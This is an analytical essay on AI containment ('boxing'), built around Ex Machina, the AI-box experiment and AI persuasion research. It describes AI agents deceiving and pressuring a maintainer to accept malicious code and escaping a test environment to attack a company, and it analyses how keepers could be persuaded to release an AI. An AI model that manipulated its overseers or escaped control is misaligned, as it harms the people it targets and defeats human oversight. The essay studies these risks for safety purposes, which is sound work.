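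This summarizes the argument fairly but misdescribes Nathan's house. Ava can cut the power herself, and Nathan wants her to try to escape. A laboratory that took containment seriously would allow neither, so his failure to contain her is weak evidence of how such a laboratory would fare.

Metavert draws a second lesson, about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. According to the page, understanding the model's inner workings is the only alternative to being seduced by its outward behaviour. The film fits this claim well. Nathan can take out Ava's mind and rewrite parts of it, but to find out whether she cares about Caleb, he watches her on camera. If he could have read her plans, he might have learned what she meant to do to him. But "only" is too strong, because he could also have kept Caleb away from the computer that controlled the doors.

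*AI in a Box Experiment*, a 2016 explainer on a personal website, introduces Yudkowsky's idea by naming two films that explore it, *Ex Machina* and *Transcendence* (2014). In the latter, a woman connects her dying husband's uploaded mind to the internet. The explainer attributes to Yudkowsky the view that a mind far more intelligent than ours would have a "non-zero chance" of getting a human to let it out. His 2002 dialogue makes the stronger claim that such an intelligence could probably take over a person's mind.

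Even the weaker claim would matter if a box had to hold for years. If every conversation carried a 1% chance of release, and no conversation affected the next, the chance of at least one release in a hundred conversations, or a little over three months at one a day, would be about 63%. Real conversations affect one another, though, because keepers might learn from a near miss or the AI might learn from its failures.

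Maynard, a scientist who specialises in the risks of new technologies, devotes a chapter of his book *Films from the Future* to the film, using it to discuss AI and superintelligence. A film is a sensible starting point for readers who wouldn't read a technical book on controlling AI.

Other prominent admirers have been more interested in Ava's mind than in her escape. The philosopher Daniel Dennett praised the film for exploring whether a computer could have the morally relevant powers of a person. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in a review for New Scientist, suggested that the film's theme was whether Ava makes a conscious person feel that Ava is conscious. Both address the question Garland says he started from more closely than Azhar does.

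### What the film offers that the games don't

Yudkowsky's secrecy about his games baffled many readers. In *shut up and do the impossible*, he quotes one who could not imagine anyone being so convincing without "any tangible incentive" to offer, and another who concluded that either the tests were fake or Yudkowsky was an evil genius with "creepy mind-control powers".

Garland gives such readers a less exotic possibility. Ava has no money to offer Caleb and no power over his mind. He moves towards releasing her in small steps, each of which seems reasonable to him at the time. A viewer who disagrees with him can point to the step where he went wrong, which is impossible with a game when only the result is known.

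Pinkgothic published the log of a game that the AI player won, so the film isn't the only complete example. But a log contains only what the players typed, while the film also shows what Caleb does between his conversations with Ava, when a good part of his change of mind happens.

Garland may also persuade the audience along with Caleb. He shows Nathan bullying Ava and keeps viewers with Caleb for much of the film, so many of them probably want her to get out. When she walks past Caleb without answering him, they discover that they made the same mistake he did. That experience might make them hesitate before claiming that no prisoner could ever persuade them to release it. Yudkowsky hoped to produce the same hesitation by telling people nothing. Garland's method fails with viewers who distrust Ava from the start, because they will leave the cinema more confident than before.

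It is also much easier to want a fictional robot to escape than to release a real one, because viewers risk nothing and can't affect what happens. Their sympathy shows that Ava is appealing, but it is only weak evidence of what they would do if they had Nathan's keycard.

### Why Ava's escape isn't evidence

Yudkowsky made the best-known objection to using a film in this way. In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he warned against treating events in a story as though someone had observed them. A person who says boxing won't work because Ava got out is making this mistake.

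Treating Ava's escape as evidence that boxing fails is a mistake. An event is evidence for a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Garland would have had much the same reasons to write the escape whether or not boxing works in reality, because a film in which Caleb declines to help and flies home would have disappointed nearly everyone. The escape is about equally likely either way, so it should not change a viewer's opinion of boxing.

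Shanahan made a related point when he spoke to Y Combinator. He thinks science fiction is very good at making people think about the issues, but "they're just stories". He also said fiction favors bad AIs, and AIs with a body and a human manner, because they make for good stories, whereas a real AI might have neither a body nor a human manner. He gave the self-driving car as an example of a robot that looks nothing like a person.

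These preferences matter because a story can mislead people even if they know it is fiction. After seeing *Ex Machina*, a viewer can easily picture a beautiful robot charming a lonely man, but may find it harder to picture an engineer following a boxed AI's technical advice without noticing what it will lead to, although Vinge thought of that danger first. The film may therefore make people more worried about AI in general while distracting them from the more likely ways an AI could escape.

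The Conversation's *Ex Machina is less a movie about the nature of AI*, a review from the time of the American premiere, complains that the film sacrifices "real intelligent argument for drama" and presents the danger from AI fairly predictably. This seems harsh on the dialogue, much of which is argument, but it is reasonable about the last twenty minutes, because the film stops being about persuasion once Ava has a knife.

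### Does Ava have a reason to leave?

White (2015) makes a more specific objection in *Ex Machina: a dangerous diversion in the AI debate*, published by Channel 4. He thinks the film gives a deeply misleading picture of the threat because Ava has no logical reason to leave the house. Somebody outside might discover and trap her. She can't have children, so she lacks what White regards as the human incentive to escape. He thinks it would be smarter for her to stay, impersonate the dead Nathan, and gain power by running his company, perhaps forever. He concludes that the film is really about an artificially created human intelligence, driven by human sentimentality into a hazardous world.

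White is right that Ava's plan looks reckless, especially if she needs to recharge as often as Garland's draft says. But his own plan for her begins after Nathan is dead and the glass door is open. She would still have to get past Nathan first, and Caleb would still be the best person to help her. White's criticism is about what Ava does after she escapes, so it doesn't address the argument against relying on a box, which is about how she gets out.

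His alternative is also more alarming than Garland's ending. An AI that secretly ran Blue Book would control most of the world's internet searches without leaving the building, and anyone who checked only whether it was still inside would think the containment had worked. An AI with no wish to see a street corner might therefore be harder to contain than Ava.

### The wrong repairs

Limiting an AI to a text terminal would reduce the danger without eliminating it, so viewers who accept the film's warning would be wrong to conclude that a terminal would have been safe. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that if superintelligence were known to be only a decade away, developers should build an oracle with no internet access and constrained answers. He saw these restrictions as a way to lower the risk, but he thought the system would still have an incentive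 to escape, either to get more computing power or to control what people asked it.

The other tempting fix is to choose a tougher guard. A less lonely man than Caleb might well have reported the first power cut, and the film can't rule this out because Garland never puts anyone else in Caleb's position. The AI-box experiment is more informative on this point because its games used people who were harder to persuade, but the method was kept secret. The film shows how a keeper might change his mind, though it uses an easy target. Writers who want to persuade a sceptic therefore have a good reason to mention both.

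### How far an illustration can go

Someone who uses the film to argue against boxing can reply that they never offered it as evidence. An illustration explains how something could happen without showing how often it does. A drawing of someone picking a lock is useful to a person who thinks locks open only with keys, even though it doesn't show how often locks are picked.

The reply is effective against the first speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue, who can't imagine anything that would make him release the AI. His claim is about what he can imagine, and a story can expand that. The story can be fictional, as long as he finds its characters believable as people and can't find a point where they act out of character.

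A writer can invent a character whom no real argument would move, so a fictional illustration is only as good as the separate reasons for believing each of its steps. Some of the steps in *Ex Machina* have good support from ordinary life. People do cover up one lie with another, and they do trust someone more after checking a warning and finding it accurate. Other steps depend on things Garland invented, such as Ava's near-perfect reading of faces, which is not evidence that a real AI could read its keeper so well.

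The film also illustrates less of the argument than writers who cite it tend to suppose. It illustrates the second premise well, that communication can change what people do, but it illustrates the third poorly, that a more capable mind would do this better, because almost everything Ava says to Caleb is something a clever human prisoner might say. Viewers cannot compare her with a weaker robot either, because none of the earlier ones had someone like Caleb to persuade.

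The film also doesn't illustrate the alternative Bostrom prefers, which is to give an AI motives that make it safe to release. Nathan isn't seen trying this with Ava. One of Y Combinator's listeners asked why the film ignores Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. Shanahan replied that Asimov made up the laws to produce good stories, most of which are about how hard the laws are to interpret. He imagined an Ava who had such laws but decided that she was human herself, and was therefore justified in protecting herself from harm. If that could happen, developers who rely on safe motives would still benefit from a box while they worked on the problem.

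The film is a good answer to people who can't see how a confined AI could talk its way out, but it gives no reason to think that any particular AI would succeed. Metavert's word "demonstrates" is therefore too strong for a screenplay. "Shows one way it might fail" would have been accurate and almost as striking.

### Garland's own view of control

Garland has a different reason for disagreeing with the safety reading. He said that if AIs are sentient, they have rights. When his interviewer from Scientific American suggested that people in the film's world would be unable to control AIs, he replied that he meant instead that "if you create them you shouldn't be trying to control them". He objected to the Puerto Rico letter on the same grounds because, as he understood it, its signatories promised to make sure that AIs would do what people want.

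In the same interview, however, he called it a statement of fact that AIs are potentially dangerous, and compared them to nuclear power, which he rather likes. He also expects people to build sentient machines eventually if they can, so he would rather discuss what to do about them than whether to allow them.

Bostrom's claim about whether keepers can contain an AI is compatible with Garland's about whether they should, so both could be right. It might be impossible to hold a sentient AI for long and also wrong to try. Shanahan thinks the film leaves open whether Ava is a machine that has gone horribly wrong or a person who understandably had to use violence to save herself. If she is a person, Caleb was right to open the door, although it went terribly for him. The film would then be a poor warning against being persuaded, because Caleb was persuaded of something true.

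A being with rights doesn't always have a right to leave. Doctors sometimes isolate a patient with a dangerous infection without denying that he is a person. This is acceptable because they have evidence of danger, treat him decently and let him go when the danger has passed. A keeper could hold a sentient AI under similar conditions. Nathan meets none of them, since he keeps Ava to study her and then intends to erase her memories. The comparison is imperfect because a patient can usually prove that he has recovered, and nobody has an equally good test for whether an AI is safe.

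Garland's principle also counts against Bostrom's preferred alternative to boxing, which is to shape what the AI wants. This is another way of getting an AI to do what people want, and Garland said he was uncomfortable with the idea of an AI doing "our bidding". Bostrom's defenders could answer that every mind gets its first desires from somewhere, and that giving a new mind kindly desires is better than locking up a mind that hates its keeper. This answer is strong if the developers choose the desires for the AI's sake as well as their own, but much weaker if they only want to make it enjoy serving them.

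A keeper who agreed with Garland would have to decide whether the AI was sentient before deciding whether he had the right to confine it. The AI's own statements would help him little, because even if Ava felt nothing, it would be just as useful for her to ask why anyone should be able to switch her off, and she would ask it in the same words.

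## What persuasion studies and real incidents say about the argument

The argument against relying on a box assumes that a more capable mind would be better at getting people to do what it wants. In 2002, Yudkowsky could test this only by playing the AI himself. Researchers can now test real AI models as persuaders, and in at least one large set of experiments the models were more persuasive than every group of people they faced. But nobody in those experiments was guarding anything, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether a keeper would give in.

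### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted fourteen minutes. The researchers matched people with persuaders at random and didn't tell them whether they were talking to a human or a machine. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about something other than politics. The researchers measured a persuader's effect as the difference between that group's final ratings and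 the final ratings of the people who talked to the persuader.

The human persuaders were skilled, and most had strong reasons to try hard. The researchers ran a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them to prepare for about eight hours. After the debaters lost, 43 of them returned for another eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

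| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points. Coaching improved the debaters by one point, which could easily be chance. None of the 318 individual persuaders had a higher estimated effect than the AI models.

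This supports part of Yudkowsky's claim. The models used only text, so an AI doesn't need Ava's face to out-persuade a person. But he claimed that an AI could take over someone's mind through a terminal, and a shift of 13 points out of 100 is a much smaller effect.

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote about 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. Across all groups, the number of claims closely predicted the persuasive effect. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

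This result suggests that people who design boxes could make an AI less persuasive by limiting it to a slow, narrow channel, which is a form of capability control. The limit also makes the AI less useful, and it doesn't make the AI harmless. The restricted AI still moved opinion about as far as a champion debater who had trained for the task, and the gatekeepers who lost the box games lost to ordinary human typists.

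Ava persuades Caleb in almost the opposite way, with short sentences and personal questions. The human persuaders who relied on stories, values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts, and the AI beat both. This is some reason to think her style is not the most dangerous one, although facts may change opinions about policy more readily than they change a decision about a person.

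### From an opinion to an open door

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an action, giving to charity. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After a conversation with a canvasser or an AI, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the comparison group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

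Opening the box is very different from giving a few pence to charity, which most people approve of. The donors broke no rule, betrayed nobody, and had not promised beforehand to keep the money whatever they heard. The researchers call the donation low-stakes and say the results might differ where more depends on the outcome.

The results for participants who began by opposing the policy look closer to a gatekeeper changing his mind. After talking to the AI, 48% of them supported it, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to the various human persuaders. But Tuxedage advises gatekeepers to decide in advance to refuse and then ignore the arguments, which is a much stronger stance than opposing a policy in a survey. The participants had agreed to a conversation and had no reason to be closed-minded.

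The effects also faded. In September 2026 the researchers asked participants for their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and found no lasting effect on giving from either the AI or the human persuaders.

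This is reassuring about elections but much less so about boxed AIs, because a keeper only has to stay persuaded long enough to let the AI out. SoundLogic, who released Tuxedage in 2013, later described the decision as a phase and no longer agreed with it. Caleb had to stay persuaded for about a day. The researchers measured the effect immediately and then not again for months, so the follow-up doesn't show how much of it remains after a day.

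The participants in these experiments also had no particular reason to distrust their partner, whereas a gatekeeper knows the AI's goal. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) put people closer to the gatekeeper's position. Quiz-takers knew that a persuader would try to steer them towards either the right answer or a wrong one, but not which. The AI persuader's instructions allowed it to lie. The models were still more persuasive than people who had an incentive to succeed, so a general warning did not cancel their advantage.

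Quiz-takers, however, have to choose an answer, so they can't type "No" as a gatekeeper can. They are more like engineers who want a boxed AI's help designing a drug and may not be able to tell a good design from a harmful one.

A direct test would have a language model play the AI against a human who has promised to refuse and will lose something by giving in. Neither Hackenburg's team nor Schoenegger's ran such a test. Hobbyists have recreated the game with a language model as the confined AI, but they openly present it as a simulation. It therefore has the weakness Hal Finney pointed out in 2002, that a gatekeeper who expects no consequences has little reason to hold out.

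### A useful adviser

Gatekeepers in the box games met the AI for one evening, whereas laboratory staff might work with theirs for months and would probably have found it helpful by the time it asked for anything. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines how a record of helpfulness affects people's judgement.

The participants answered thirty questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers decided in advance whether an AI adviser would argue for the correct answer in all of the first four conversations, in half of them or in none. They used the fifth conversation to measure how much influence the adviser had after the first four.

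Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation followed the helpful models 67% of the time and the consistently wrong ones 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants could not tell the two apart, and the consistently wrong models persuaded them 48% of the time. Trust in the models usually started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In a separate comparison, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%, and a good record helped the AI advisers more than the human ones.

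In one of the published conversations, a model that has been right four times in a row talks a participant out of a correct answer. Caleb makes a similar mistake when Ava's accurate warning about Nathan leads him to trust her about something he can't check. A real keeper would face the same problem, because he can check the AI's chemistry but can't learn whether the AI is safe to release until he has released it.

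The stakes for the participants were again very small, and the 123 people in the first experiment were psychology students. People who scored high on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking were the hardest to persuade, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. A laboratory could take both facts into account when choosing and training its keepers.

### Attachment to a chatbot

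Some people have changed their minds about an AI without anyone trying to persuade them. In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its conversational language model, LaMDA, used discriminatory language. While talking with it, he came to believe that it was sentient, and he went public. Burtell and Woodside, who recount the case in *Artificial Influence* (2023), describe this as inadvertent persuasion. Lemoine's situation was much like Caleb's, since his employer had asked him to examine an AI on one question and he ended up advocating for it on another.

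A few months later, a software engineer described the experience first-hand in *How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI*, a LessWrong post of 12 January 2023 (blaked, 2023). He wrote that he had thought Lemoine had gone completely mad. He had studied AI safety for years and believed that advanced AI was the greatest threat to human survival. He had also seen *Ex Machina* and smiled at how gullible people in such stories were.

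Then he spent several days talking to a chatbot character called Charlotte, which he had created with a one-line description of a perfect girlfriend. He found the character funny and clever, and began to miss it when he was doing other things. The conversation turned to whether it was ethical to keep Charlotte imprisoned for his entertainment. He felt he was in the wrong, and answered that he couldn't do anything because he had no access to the software. Afterwards he started planning to train another model on their saved conversations, so that the character could return with a better memory. He wrote that if Charlotte had been a truly general AI, he might have been unable to resist letting it out.

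His attachment ended when he restarted the conversation and the character began to talk cheerfully about manipulating people. He recognised that it was probably imitating stories about evil machines, but this was enough to make him stop.

This is one man's account of himself, and he says he was depressed at the time and had just come out of a relationship. A reader pointed out that whenever the chatbot produced nonsense, he let it pass or changed the subject, which kept the conversation feeling human. Another replied that he was willingly deceiving himself because he wanted the experience. He also never had to decide whether to let an AI out, as a gatekeeper does, because he had no way to release one.

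His account does count against the claim, made by a reader of pinkgothic's log, that nobody who worried about unfriendly AI would have given in. blaked had worried about it for years, yet within days he was planning to improve the character's memory. The chatbot had no known aim of its own, and it was far weaker than the models in the 2025 and 2026 experiments.

Those experiments leave attachment mostly untested. Jones and colleagues mention it as one reason short studies might underestimate an AI's influence, but they didn't measure it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and suggest that humans may still have an advantage because messages from someone a person already knows can be unusually effective. But a person who talks to a chatbot every night may no longer regard it as a stranger. Burtell and Woodside observe that the companion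 chatbot Xiaoice became popular with far more than the small minority one might expect to want an artificial romantic partner.

### Two incidents in 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a situation closer to that of a real gatekeeper. In July 2026, AISI was testing AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks by themselves, on a cybersecurity exercise. In ten of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It deceived and pressured a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes the project accepts. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. AISI has found no evidence of harm from any of the runs.

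The maintainer was able and entitled to say yes but had a good reason to say no, and a capable AI was trying to change the answer. Hardly anyone in the persuasion experiments was in that position, so the maintainer's refusal is evidence for the first speaker in the 2002 dialogue, who said he could always say no.

It is also a single case. After one refusal, the method that put Yudkowsky's chance of winning between 15% and 95% would put the chance of a maintainer giving in between 0% and about 98%. The maintainer also had two advantages over a gatekeeper in the game, needing nothing from the agent and being able to inspect the code. In the game, the AI player decides what any inspection finds. AISI is only partly reassured by the outcome, and says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being alert.

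AISI had deliberately given the agent internet access, and the agent used it to pursue the task AISI had set, not to escape. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The second speaker in the 2002 dialogue assumed that the AI would want to get out, but this agent had a reason to manipulate a human simply because the human was an obstacle to finishing its task. AISI adds that it doesn't know how far the agent believed the situation was real, and that some of the agents had faulty instructions that made the exercise look impossible to solve by permitted means.

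In the other incident, earlier in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment without any keeper agreeing to let them out, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, August 2026).

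The Hugging Face case strengthens the conclusion that developers shouldn't rely on a box, without depending on the premise about persuasion. The agents didn't ask a gatekeeper to let them out, so even one with perfect willpower would have made no difference. Yudkowsky deliberately excluded such escapes from his game, which was right for the dispute he was trying to settle.

Both incidents also suggest that a keeper's effort might do more good if spent on monitoring, which doesn't require winning an argument with the AI. At AISI, general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The agents had been active for up to three days by then, and AISI says that monitoring designed for the exercise could have caught them sooner.

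### A hundred conversations and three keepers

If each conversation had a 1% chance of ending in release (an invented figure), the chance of at least one release in a hundred conversations would be about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). This calculation assumes that the conversations are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chance in the next.

The findings on trust make this doubtful. If an AI keeps proving useful, each conversation may make the next one riskier. If the chance of release rises steadily from 1% in the first conversation to 5% in the hundredth, the total chance over all hundred is about 95%. But if the keeper catches the AI in a lie during the second week, his trust may collapse, and the later conversations may add almost nothing to the total.

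Differences between keepers matter even more. If one keeper in a hundred would give in at the first request and the other ninety-nine never would, a keeper picked at random has a 1% chance of releasing the AI in the first conversation. If he doesn't release it then, he never will, so the total risk over a hundred conversations with him is also 1%. If every conversation instead carried an independent 1% chance, the total would be 63%. A single conversation with each keeper would not reveal which case applies.

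The obvious remedy is to require several people to agree, which Yudkowsky's rules excluded. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of three keepers would give in 30% of the time. If they decide independently and all three must consent, the chance of release is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. The risk grows if the AI can keep asking. After 25 independent requests, the chance that the committee has agreed at least once is about 50%.

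But three colleagues are unlikely to decide independently. They work for the same company, read the same test results and hear from the same AI, and the first to be persuaded may try to persuade the others. An argument that works on one is also more likely to work on the rest. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI had a clear advantage in 45 of the 49 subgroups of people they examined, so choosing members from different backgrounds may help less than one would hope.

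Suppose that 20% of the time the AI has an argument strong enough to persuade each keeper with 90% probability, and that the rest of the time each keeper gives in with 15% probability. Each keeper still gives in 30% of the time overall, but the chance that all three give in is now 0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.15³, or about 15%. That is more than five times the 2.7% chance if they decided independently. If the three always decided alike, the committee would be no safer than one keeper.

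A laboratory can lower the chance of release by choosing members who are unlikely to fail together. It could keep one member from talking to the AI, or permanently assign one to argue against release. One member who reliably refuses is enough to prevent release, however persuasive the AI is with the other two.

This works only if the door actually requires all three people to consent. If any one of them could open it alone, and each had the same 30% chance of agreeing, independent of the others, the chance of release would be 66%. Nathan's house had this weakness once Caleb had borrowed the keycard, and the internet has it too when an agent can take its request to someone else after one maintainer refuses.
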